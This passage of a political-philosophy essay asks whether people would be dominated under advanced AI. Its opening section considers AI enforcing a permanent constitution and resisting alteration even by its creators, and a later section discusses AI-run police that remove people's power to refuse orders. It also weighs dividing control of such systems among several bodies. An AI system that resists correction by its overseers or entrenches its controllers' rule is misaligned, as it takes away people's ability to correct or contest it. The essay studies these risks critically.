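Someone could try to close all these gaps by having AI enforce a permanent constitution and resist any attempt to alter it, even by its creators. "AGI and Lock-in" (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could make this possible. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets the rules it inherits. Digital systems can store an exact record of what the founders wanted, keep copies in many places and correct errors by comparing them. AI could settle new disputes by consulting that record, and could run the police and army needed to defend the constitution. The paper suggests that such an institution might last for millions of years or longer.

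The constitution does extremely well on the four questions. Nobody can undo it, no matter what they are willing to give up, and the machines would notice any attempt and enforce the rules themselves. If the constitution guaranteed Ines an income and the right to publish, her immunity would be stronger than any that a legislature has granted.

The trouble is that people might have made an injustice permanent. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment to keep the slave states in the Union. It would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and four years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the states had ratified the earlier amendment and machines had enforced it without fail, four million people and their descendants would have remained slaves.

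Republicans disagree about whether anyone would dominate people under such a regime. By Lovett's standard there would be very little domination, as with the peasants' forty days, because the rules are public and completely reliable. Pettit's 2026 paper instead distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only carry them out, such as a team of lifeguards with a fixed response for each emergency. Pettit says even this team would dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI guardian would constantly have to decide what the founders' words meant in cases they never imagined, and nobody could appeal. So people might escape the founders' discretion but become subject to the guardian's. If the guardian had no discretion at all, people would have no master, but they would have to live with every mistake in the text. Sparrow has the same worry about hardwired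 friendliness, and here it would apply to a whole legal order.

A more cautious design would protect only the means of correction. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that abolish democracy or human dignity, but its last article allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. An AI could likewise refuse to let anyone cancel elections or shut the courts, while accepting changes to nearly everything else if enough citizens approved. The public could then undo the binding, but the directors could not do so alone. However, the AI would have to tell genuine votes from forged ones, and the firm would probably be counting the votes in the provider's country.

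## Popular control and contestation when power is very unequal

Myerson's captains could make a ruler keep his promises, and Parliament could make the king repay his debts, but neither did much for people outside those groups. Republicans want everyone to share in controlling the government. Pettit gives the most detailed account of how they could, and his critics reply that a public strong enough to control a government is strong enough to dominate anyone it likes. Both sides assume that people can resist a government if they have to.

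### Authors and editors

Suppose you keep taking impulsive weekend trips abroad that you cannot afford. You give a friend your passport and tell her to return it only at a week's notice. When she refuses to hand it over on a Friday evening, she interferes with you but does not dominate you, because she is acting on terms you set. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit wants citizens to have a similar relationship with the state.

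He admits that the comparison is imperfect. You did not set up the state, it has power over millions of other people too, and they will never all agree on its terms. If you alone could dictate what it did, you would dominate them, so the most you can ask for is an equal share in controlling it.

Citizens exercise this control partly by choosing who governs and partly by objecting to what the government does. Pettit compares these roles to those of an author and an editor. Voters are indirect authors because they choose the people who write the laws. Someone who challenges a law in court, complains to an ombudsman or marches in protest is like an editor, who cannot write the text but can get it corrected. In *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2004) links these two kinds of control to two mistakes a democracy can make. Elections help with the mistake of overlooking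 a policy that people's shared reasons support, and contestation helps with the mistake of adopting one that those reasons do not support. In a lecture to the Royal Society of New South Wales, Pettit (2024) adds "disciplinary" devices, which the constitution prescribes to constrain government from within.

Having such procedures is not enough. People must share control equally, and their control must be effective and must not depend on the government's willingness to tolerate it.

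Equal control can be useless to the person who has it. On Kolodny's account of formal voting procedures, two people have equal influence if they are equally likely to cast the deciding vote, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. In a committee of three that decides by majority, each member casts the deciding vote when the other two disagree, which happens in half of the possible patterns. If two members always vote together, the third never casts the deciding vote, but her influence is still equal by this definition. Kolodny accepts this kind of result, and Pettit calls Kolodny's conception of democratic procedures rather minimal.

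People's control over a government can also be effective only because the government allows it. Pettit thinks that even a committee that always ruled on grounds its citizens accepted as relevant would dominate them, for the same reason a benevolent dictator would. A customer council would have the same defect if the provider consulted it faithfully but could dissolve it. For Pettit, people's readiness to resist makes their control independent of the government's goodwill. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) quote his ideal of "resistance-prone" citizens and a "resistance-averse" government.

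### A prison near your home

Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your home. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", citizens have enough control if you have good reason to see the decision as bad luck, like a flood, rather than as a sign that the authorities are hostile or indifferent to you. You may still think the decision is a mistake and campaign to reverse it.

The test is whether the system would have produced the same decision regardless of officials' feelings. If a minister chose a town for a prison out of spite, but the proper procedure would have put it there anyway, the decision passes. The test is hard to apply to a single decision because nobody can observe what would have happened if the minister had not been spiteful.

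A series of decisions is more informative than a single one. If ten towns are equally suitable and the government gives each an equal chance every time, the chance that a prison, an incinerator and a motorway all go to the same town is one in a hundred. Its residents may reasonably suspect something other than luck. But if their town has the cheapest land, an impartial formula could send every such project there, and they would have a complaint about fairness even though nobody wished them ill.

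In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes three powers that citizens need to control. A state has corralling power if it can force people to live under it or stop them from leaving. It has discriminatory power if it can treat like cases differently, and discretionary power if it can impose whatever general laws it likes. He would limit corralling power with a constitutional right to leave, and discriminatory power with the rule of law and independent judges. Discretionary power is the hardest to limit, because a law can apply to everyone and still reflect only the rulers' wishes. He relies on elections and contestation to limit it.

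The provider has all three powers. It can freeze the account of anyone who books a flight abroad, single out Ines, and change its terms for everybody at once. Hume's civilised monarchy would limit only the provider's power to single her out.

### Three kind masters

The coalition problem is that other people could always gang up on you, and it is harder to escape once the public has to be strong. In *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, Dowding (2011) thinks that Pettit's view that only actual coalitions dominate has a drawback. On that view, we can no longer tell who dominates whom from institutions alone, because it also depends on how people are disposed to act and what they expect of one another.

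Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses this problem to object to popular control. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to join in, the slave clearly depends on their refusal. Simpson argues that even if all three are kind, the slave is still at their mercy, because only their goodwill keeps them from joining forces against him.

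His real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single attacker worries him. But when an angry Brahmin looks for helpers, the Dalit's safety depends on whether the bystanders join in. If every villager sincerely gave up caste prejudice, he could draw water without thinking of danger, but only because the villagers had changed their minds. Republicans hold that a master's change of mind does not make his slave free.

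Pettit cannot simply deny that unorganised people have collective power, because his theory depends on it. Nobody makes a revolution alone, so if the public can resist the state, it must have a power that no member has individually. Simpson compares this to three officials who can launch a nuclear missile only by turning their keys at the same moment. If the public lacks such a power, the state dominates everyone. But if the public has it over the state, then the benevolent masters also have it over their slave, and your neighbours have it over you.

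An equal share in the public's decisions does not solve this problem. A gang member whom the others attack takes no comfort from having had as much say as they did.

In Kolodny's simpler version of the objection, a public that restrains the state can hurt anyone by ceasing to restrain it, because the state will then hurt that person. Gregory separates the worry that the state inevitably dominates its citizens from the worry that majorities inevitably do. Pettit's institutions are meant to answer the first worry, but Simpson argues that they do so only by making the second worse.

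### What a hostile majority can do

Lovett and Pettit give the same answer as in the case of the professor's students, who cannot act together unless they can count on one another. They add that a group also needs a shared plan. Two people who would each like to attack a woman jogging through a park must each know that the other is willing, and they must agree on a time and place. In a healthy society, neither can easily find out whether the other is willing, because suggesting the attack to the wrong person is risky.

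On this view, the three kind masters dominate their slave only if they already know that they could count on one another and how they would act together. A master acting alone doesn't need to know this about anyone else, so his kindness does not reduce his power. Simpson's claim that every possible group dominates everyone therefore no longer follows. The view also means accepting Dowding's point that domination depends partly on expectations.

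Lovett and Pettit think the public can meet these conditions for resisting a government without meeting them for attacking an individual. Where people expect support if they protest against an abuse of the constitution, someone who tries to raise a mob against a neighbour should expect opposition. In 2026 Pettit added that the public, unlike a government, only follows set plans, as the lifeguards in his example do, so it can only do things for which it has a procedure, such as voting or suing. Drivers work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to organise an attack on cyclists.

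He gives Kolodny a similar answer. There is a plan by which people restrain the state, but none by which they all stop.

Both replies have difficulty with a hostile majority. In November 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters used an ordinary constitutional procedure, the popular initiative, to ban the building of minarets. The country had four minarets, and the government and parliament opposed the ban. The voters did not need to invent a plan, because the constitution already provided a procedure they could use against a minority.

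Pettit can say that a good constitution would not let a majority do this, since it should remove discriminatory power. That seems right, but somebody must then uphold the constitution against the majority, and in his theory the public does that. People can also stop protecting others without coordinating. In the decades after the American Civil War, for example, many white Northerners lost interest in whether Black Southerners could vote, and each could do so separately.

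Lovett and Pettit say that popular resistance may fail where a government intimidates people or where people stop caring. They show that your neighbours do not dominate you merely by being numerous, but their republic still depends on enough citizens continuing to care about one another's rights. Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, as older republicans believed, and that Pettit must give up the demand for purely external checks. The Swiss vote supports at least his point that procedures alone will not protect an unpopular minority.

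### Who gets to be an editor

In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) and earlier articles, the American political theorist John McCormick argues that Pettit would have judges, tribunals and expert bodies hear too many objections, though their members mostly come from the elite and tend to share its outlook. Rich people can also afford to keep objecting. Machiavelli, by contrast, admired the Roman tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them from the nobles.

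McCormick proposes a modern tribunate for the United States, made up of 51 citizens chosen by lottery to serve for one year. Wealthy citizens and established politicians would be ineligible. During their term, the tribunes could veto one federal law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, call a referendum and start impeachments. The lottery would prevent donors from choosing the tribunes, but donors could still try to influence them afterwards.

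The charge is partly unfair, because Pettit includes the media and the streets among the places where people can object, and wants safeguards against "a moneyed or cultural elite" gaining special influence over representatives. But listing safeguards does not show that they would work when wealth is very unequal. Pansardi (2016), in *Democracy, domination and the distribution of power*, argues that equal voting rights do not give people an equal chance to influence decisions, because influence also depends on money and other resources. She asks only for an end to inequalities severe enough to let some people dominate others, not for equal wealth. In the extreme case, one party has everything that a second party needs, and the second has nothing to offer in return.

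Ines is close to that extreme. A court might hear her case against the provider, but she would prepare it with the provider's software, pay her lawyer through its payment system and face an opponent that could afford many appeals. Stricter rules about standing and legal costs would help a little. White (2014), who discusses McCormick's theory alongside Pettit's, thinks capitalist societies always face a risk of oligarchy and need robust institutions to counter it. A tribunate might suit Ines better than a court because it could take up her case without waiting for her to pay, but the tribunes would also bank with the provider.

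### Why soldiers sometimes refuse

If the provider ignored the court and the tribunes, Ines would have to rely on other people's willingness to disobey. Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in his youth around 1550, that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and gets the rest from his subjects. If they stop supporting him, he will fall without a fight, like a colossus that has lost its pedestal. La Boétie also described how a tyrant keeps their support. Five or six people have his ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

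Pettit accuses La Boétie of a fallacy. Subjects keep a despot in power by paying taxes and obeying, each expecting the others to do the same, but it does not follow that they can stop together, since they may have no plan for doing so. Kuran's model of hidden opposition, in which people who would all protest wait for one another, supports Pettit. Subjects fail to act together against a tyrant for the same reason that a crowd fails to act together against the jogger.

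People do sometimes overcome a large inequality of power. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of people who will join a peaceful campaign. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, who may then change sides. Defections by the security forces made success much more likely. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army rebelled after a stolen election. President Marcos sent tanks against the rebels, but crowds blocked the way and the troops refused to run them over. Chenoweth also tells of a Serbian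 policeman who ignored an order to shoot in October 2000 because he thought his children were in the crowd.

These figures probably make nonviolence look somewhat more effective than it is. They include only campaigns that attracted at least a thousand people, which leaves out many that failed early, and people may take up arms mostly where peaceful protest is hopeless. Success rates have also fallen. In a 2020 article, "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance", Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. (Violent ones did even worse, at 8 per cent.) Nonviolent campaigns had become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population, and they relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes. Governments had also learned how to divide and outlast them.

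Mass protest may achieve little if the police have no ties to the protesters, as happened in Bahrain. In 2011 more than 6 per cent of the population joined protests against the monarchy, a share that had almost always been enough for success elsewhere. But most of the protesters were Shia, and the government had filled its largely Sunni security forces with recruits from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan. Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government, and the uprising failed.

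### Replacing the power to refuse

Automated police would have no relatives in a crowd, and so would lack that reason to disobey orders to attack it. If AI also did the work of officials and most employees, a strike would do the rulers little harm, and La Boétie's six thousand would have nothing to withhold. People could still assemble, but they would lose the two main ways that assembling has hurt governments. They might also fail to meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions for acting together, because a firm that carried everyone's messages could stop people from learning how many others were ready to protest. Foreign pressure would remain, as would any shame the rulers felt.

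The most direct substitute is to divide control of the AI itself. Suppose that any change to the police system's instructions needs approval from three of five separate bodies, perhaps a court, a parliamentary committee, a regional government, a tribunate and the firm. If each body decides independently and has a 20 per cent chance of approving an abuse, the abuse succeeds about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if one body decides. Requiring all five to approve cuts this to 0.03 per cent. But if each body also has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a needed correction, requiring all five would block it 67 per cent of the time, while requiring three would block it only 6 per cent of the time.

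These numbers depend on the bodies being independent. If they all take advice from the same AI, they may all make the same mistake. Their members could also conspire, like Simpson's officials with the nuclear keys, and people who meet every week can easily learn whether they could count on one another. Choosing some members by lot, for short terms, would make conspiracy harder. The locks must also hold against the firm's own engineers, because otherwise the firm could ignore the vote.

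Legislators could instead preserve some of people's power to refuse orders. They could require a human officer to carry out every arrest and approve every account freeze, and forbid anyone to punish an officer who refuses an unlawful order. In the earlier example, each of twenty officers might refuse to help arrest the opposition's journalists. If machines replaced ten of them, the order would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. If machines could step in whenever an officer refused, the order would always succeed, and the right to refuse would be little more than a right to resign. Governments would also be tempted to fill the remaining posts with loyalists, as Bahrain's did.

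Independent access to comparable AI would restore some of what Ines has lost as an editor. She could use it to examine the firm's accounts, prepare her case and check the counting of votes, and protesters could use it to find one another. It would have to run on computers that the firm could not switch off, and be good enough to detect what the firm was using its own system to hide. Even then, it would help her show that the firm had broken the law, but it would not help her make the firm stop. If it helped protesters find one another, it would also help a lynch mob do so, and Lovett and Pettit's jogger is safe partly because her would-be attackers cannot easily meet.

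Simpson doubts that people can protect anyone without becoming a threat themselves, but adds in passing that "perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection". A law-following AI with no will of its own could free Ines from depending on her neighbours' virtue, but she would still depend on whoever could retrain it. How control over the AI is divided therefore matters more than how well it behaves.

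Once the provider no longer needs people, it has no reason to accept any of these arrangements. Citizens would have to secure the arrangements earlier, while the provider's engineers could still walk out and its police could still refuse to enforce its orders.

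## Whether a fair share granted at discretion is just

A provider that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might still share its wealth fairly. Everyone would be well off, but only as long as the provider chose. In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume held that beings in such a weak position could receive kindness but not justice.

### Gentle usage

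Hume imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but we would not be bound by justice in how we treated them. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

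Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules about property and promises. These rules let people keep what they make, sell it or leave it to their children, and rely on one another's word. Justice goes beyond kindness by requiring others to respect these rules even when they feel unkind or want the property themselves. In Hohfeld's terms, Hume's creatures have only permissions, and justice would give them claims.

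Hume withholds justice from creatures too weak to resist us because he thinks it binds people only where it is useful to society. If nature supplied everything as freely as air, nobody would need property, since anyone who lost something could easily take another. If all people cared about others as much as themselves, nobody would need contracts. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever could save them, regardless of who owns it. And where one group is too weak to resist, the strong suffer no inconvenience from taking what they like, so Hume thinks rules to restrain them would be useless.

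But the creatures would find property rights extremely useful. Since Hume says the merit of justice comes from public utility, he can ignore this benefit only if the creatures are not part of the public. He leaves them out because society "supposes a degree of equality". Their weakness therefore excludes them from the group whose interests count, so no harm they suffer can be a reason to include them.

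Hume described two conditions that would make justice unnecessary, plenty and universal benevolence, but a generous AI holder's abundance and goodwill would meet neither. The plenty he imagined had no owner, whereas a firm can cut off the wealth it hands out. In his example of universal benevolence, everyone is benevolent and everyone depends equally on others. He thought married couples came close to this and that the law assumed as much when it abolished the division of possessions between them, though English law did so by giving the husband nearly everything.

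Hume said that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. His other examples give less reason to expect gentle usage. He wrote that Europeans imagined they stood in the same relation to American Indians, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also wrote that men in many nations held women in something like slavery, but that women could usually win a share in all the rights of society by their "insinuation, address, and charms". Wives in Hume's Britain had not won such a share in property rights. Winning rights by charm also looks much like what Pettit calls liberation by ingratiation.

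Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the passage more hopefully, as Hume's explanation of how the scope of justice widens. On this reading, as people live more closely with those they dominate and share their feelings, they notice their resentment and gradually extend justice to them. None of Hume's real examples quite matches the imaginary creatures, since even animals can make us feel something. This reading makes Hume more attractive, but it offers little to people whose rulers can live without ever meeting them.

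Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports Brian Barry's observation that humans would be the weak creatures if they met a species with advanced technology. She doubts that humanity, in Hume's sense, would protect them well. People feel sympathy for almost everyone but act on it for few, and Hume lets the strong decide how much to do for the weak. Treating the weak gently also does nothing to make them less weak.

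### Moved for their own good

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume's creatures can obey and give up possessions. They resent their inferior status and being at their superiors' mercy, but can do nothing about it. She also questions whether those who do not make the rules must be excluded from their protection, since adults can agree on laws that give rights to children, who do not make laws. She suggests that the most charitable reading of Hume is that creatures who have no part in making the rules cannot depend on them for protection. This is a republican complaint, though Hume does not present it as one.

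In a 2011 talk, *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, Michael Ridge argues that Hume's best reply to the usual objections commits him to "an odious form of paternalism". Zagorac retells Ridge's example, in which travellers in an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The travellers offer to take the beings to another planet where they would live just as well. The beings refuse, but the travellers move them anyway, for their own good. On Hume's account, the rescue is humane, and the beings have no right to refuse it because they are too weak for justice to protect them.

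Ryan Pollock (2016) defends Hume by giving a different reason for the creatures' exclusion. He thinks Hume meant them to be incapable of the "pain of dependence", the unease of depending completely on someone more powerful. Beings who can feel this pain have reason to resent being left out of justice. Without it, Hume's creatures would not consider themselves wronged when someone managed their lives for them, so Pollock concludes that paternalism towards them is not objectionable.

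Pollock's reading is hard to reconcile with Hume's text. Hume writes that the creatures cannot make us feel their resentment, so he seems to grant that they have some. Pollock's reading would still help human beings, who clearly can feel the pain of dependence, as Mason's letter to the London merchants shows. On his reading, however, a ruler could escape the duties of justice by removing people's capacity for this pain. Hill's deferential wife could presumably still come to be troubled by her dependence, but someone who could shape people's characters from birth might produce people who never would.

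Jonathan Parry would object to the rescue even if no one minded it. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he argues that competent people have a right to control how others promote their good, much like their right to control how others use their bodies. On his view, the travellers wrong the beings by rescuing them without their agreement, even if the new planet is lovely.

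### Two countries with the same income

Suppose two countries each pay every resident $3,000 a month and provide the same schools and hospitals. In the grant country, a company funds all of this and can change or stop any of it at will. In the claim country, the payments are debts that independent courts enforce and the payer cannot cancel, though citizens can change the law by a large majority. After twenty years without a missed payment in either country, a resident called Noor receives nothing one March.

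| | Revocable grants | Enforceable claims with immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Noor can say that the company has been unkind | She can say that it owes her the money |
| Planning | She must guess how long its generosity will last | She can borrow against her income |
| Remedy | She can ask the company to reconsider | She can sue, and the court can seize its assets |
| Standing | She is a beneficiary | She is a creditor |

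*The Nature and Value of Rights* (Feinberg, 1970) describes Nowheresville, a place rather like the grant country, where people are kinder than in our world but hardly anyone has rights. Masters usually reward good servants, who are grateful but never feel aggrieved if a master forgets, since he owed them nothing. Feinberg allows people in Nowheresville to have duties, but only duties owed to God or a sovereign and not to the people who benefit. He compares this to a small boy who has kicked his brother and will apologise to his father but not to the brother. Likewise, the company might have a duty under its charter to pay residents, but if it failed, it would apologise to its trustees and not to Noor.

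Claims also make a difference when nothing has gone wrong. If a flood leaves the payer short of money, Noor can tell it to keep one month's payment. This would be generous of her in the claim country, where she is owed the money, but in the grant country she has no debt to forgive.

Feinberg thought people need to be able to make claims in order to respect themselves. Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of course notes, objects that being able to criticise might be enough. Noor can criticise the company, though she may hesitate while it pays for her groceries. Another set of notes from Pomona College suggests that lacking rights damages self-respect more clearly when people think that others have them. This is Noor's position if the company can enforce its property rights and she cannot enforce hers.

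Planning, by contrast, depends on how likely the company is to stop paying. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a permanent income of $36,000 a year is worth $900,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the payments will end for good, it is worth only about $713,000. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, it is worth about $898,000, and few lenders would care about the difference. Noor could then plan almost as well in the grant country as in the claim country, but she would still have no right to the money.

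### Who has what

If justice concerns who has what, the two countries are equally just. In both, everyone has the same income, and everyone has enough, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks matters more than equality. The grant country is more fragile, but on this view fragility alone does not make it unjust. People who hold this view can also count security as one of the goods a society distributes. Residents of the grant country have less security than their neighbours, but they all have the same amount, and a sufficiently reliable company could make the shortfall trivial.

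Martha Nussbaum, who judges societies by what their members are able to do and be, is suspicious of theories that put procedure first. She compares them to a cook who tells her guests the pasta must be good because it came out of the best machine on the market, when the guests will want to judge it by its taste. Someone whose child needs an operation may be just as suspicious of a theory that starts with who controls the hospital.

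This is a strong case, and it rightly does not excuse neglect for being unintended. But it treats Noor's lack of any say over her income as a risk to her share, when she would still lack that say even if the risk were negligible. Anyone who thinks the kindly master's slave lacks something besides security will think the same of Noor.

### Who cuts the cake

Forst (2014), in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, contrasts two pictures of justice. In the familiar one, a mother divides a cake among her children. Philosophers argue over whether she should give equal slices or bigger ones to the hungriest, and seldom ask who baked the cake or who gets to be the mother. Forst thinks justice starts with those questions. In his picture, justice concerns how people stand towards one another, and its basic demand is that nobody should rule others without reasons those others could accept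 as equals.

Forst says that a great Leviathan handing out manna might be good, at least compared with dire need, but would have little to do with justice. On his view, the grant country is unjust whatever the size of the payments. If the company doubled them, residents would be better off but would have no more say. Forst also distinguishes misfortune from injustice. Someone ruined by an earthquake and someone cheated by an employer may both need $10,000, but the first has a claim on other people's solidarity, while the employer owes the second the money.

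One could object that the grant country is unjust only by definition, because Forst reserves the word "justice" for relations of power. He replies that arbitrariness has always been the opposite of justice. He adds that people who fight injustice want extra goods less than they want others to stop dominating them or overruling their claims. That is true of many struggles, but hungry people have also rioted just to get bread.

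Elizabeth Anderson gave a better argument, to my mind the most persuasive on this side, in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999).

Anderson imagined a State Equality Board that posts compensation cheques to people with bad luck, each with a letter explaining that the recipient is ugly, untalented or dull. Even if the amounts were exactly what a fair distribution required, the letters would insult the recipients. Anderson concluded that equality aims to end oppression and let people live together as equals, which no distribution of money can guarantee.

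Lovett and Pettit would also condemn the grant country. In his 2010 book, Lovett treats a society as just to the extent that it minimises domination. If an unelected council could amend the claim country's laws on its own, the two would disagree, as they do about the peasants' forty days. Lovett would still consider the claim country a great improvement on the grant country. Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, holds that such laws leave people at the mercy of whoever maintains them, so he would want Noor to share equally in controlling the council. Forst would want this too, and would also give the worst-off a qualified veto over arrangements that undermine their equal standing.

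Secure claims are not enough for justice either. The claim country could guarantee $10,000 a month to a tenth of its residents and $100 to everyone else, and its courts could enforce both sums. Forst deals with this by dividing justice into two stages. A society must first give everyone the power to demand and contest reasons, and its members must then use that power to settle on shares they can justify to those who get least.

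Advanced AI would make another part of the relational view harder to defend. Forst quotes John Rawls, who thought that justice concerns setting fair terms for people who produce things together, not dividing a stock of goods among people who had no part in making it. If machines made nearly everything, most people would have no part in production, and the company could say that they had contributed nothing. Forst answers that cooperation includes sharing a social and political order, so people who cannot work have the same claim as others not to be dominated. On his view, Noor is entitled to a say even if she has no job.

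### Whether the rich deserve thanks

Kant doubted that rich people who help the poor deserve much credit. In a passage of *The Metaphysics of Morals* that Forst quotes, Kant says that people can usually afford to be generous because an unjust government has favoured them, creating the inequality that makes others need their help. He then asks whether such help "really deserve[s] to be called beneficence at all".

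Kant thought beneficence was a duty of love, and Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that no one has a right to compel such duties. Loriaux, in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, adds that Kant thought beneficence creates unequal status between giver and receiver, and presupposes a baseline of justice. If money should already have belonged to the poor, giving it to them is closer to repaying a debt than to beneficence. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also allows the state to tax the wealthy to support people who cannot support themselves, so the law can demand some of this help.

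Kant blames the government for the inequality, whether or not the rich man stole anything, so the company's founders would not fully answer him by saying that they broke no law and made their fortune by inventing something useful. But Kant wrote only that such wealth was unjust "for the most part", so the founders' history matters. If they had paid fair taxes under fair laws and then given away more than they owed, Noor could reasonably thank them for the extra, but not for keeping the power to take it back.

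### A generous master or a poor republic

Even if a country that grants fair shares at discretion is unjust, it may be better to live in than the alternatives. Forst accepts that a dictatorship that secured people's basic capabilities would by some standards be better than a destitute democracy, though no more just. Pettit allows that the demand to respect someone may give way in a "catastrophic moral horror", such as when killing one person is the only way to save millions.

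China and India offer a real but imperfect comparison. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen noted in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions of people, while democratic India had had no famine near that scale since independence. A free press and opposition parties make it hard for a government to ignore a famine. But in the 1980s India's ordinary death rate was about 12 per thousand, compared with 7 in China. Across India's 781 million people, that difference meant 3.9 million more deaths a year, so every eight years or so India's higher death rate killed more people than China's famine had.

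These figures make it hard to argue that freedom from a master always matters more than welfare. But the Indian state of Kerala achieved much lower mortality under elected governments, so the figures do not show that people had to choose between the two. China's one-party state had also caused the famine, and its people could not remove the leaders responsible.

The case for preferring a generous master to violence with no master is even stronger, because a hundred armed neighbours can be far more dangerous than one master. A violent country is also rarely free of domination, since whoever has the most guns in a village can usually do as he likes. Someone who wants to minimise domination, as Lovett does, could therefore choose the grant country over the violent one without giving any weight to income.

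Neither comparison gives the company a reason to keep its power to revoke. Incomes are the same in the country where residents hold them as claims, so residents would lose no income if their grants became claims. The company could give up its power to revoke, just as a slave owner could free his slave, so it cannot defend that power by pointing to the children its hospitals save. Any payer needs some flexibility for emergencies, but the public could control it, as Alaskans do through the officials they elect to set their dividend.

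People choosing between a poor republic and a fair share that a master can revoke should also consider whether they could later reverse the choice. The republic may become richer, but people under a master whom nobody can remove may never get to choose again. This is a strong reason not to accept such a master for a modest gain in income, but a weaker one when refusing would mean that many people die soon, because they would not live to benefit if the republic later succeeded.

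### When the powerful will not yield

Calling the arrangement unjust still has a point even if Noor and her neighbours cannot make the company give up its power. They cannot have a duty to do what they are unable to do, but the company's directors can give up the power without being forced, and if the arrangement is unjust, they should. Forst's and Pettit's theories do not exempt the directors from this duty, whereas Hume's would, because he thought justice did not restrain people whom nobody could resist.

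The judgement also affects what residents should ask for. If the company's only failing were that it might pay too little, they should ask for more money. If it is wrong for the company to decide alone, they should ask for contracts, outside courts and a share in control, and might reasonably accept a smaller income in exchange. Slaves sometimes kept garden plots and holidays because they treated them as their due. Whether residents should say aloud that they are owed their income is a question of prudence, since Hammond's slaves lost privileges when other people criticised slavery.

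Finally, suppose the company had handed enforcement to machines that made the terms impossible to change, even for its directors. Forst distinguishes arbitrary rule, which is a human wrong, from contingency, which is a fact of life. Residents could still blame the people who set up the system and demand compensation from any who were alive. But they could no longer demand that anyone change it, and their complaint would be more like a complaint about the climate.
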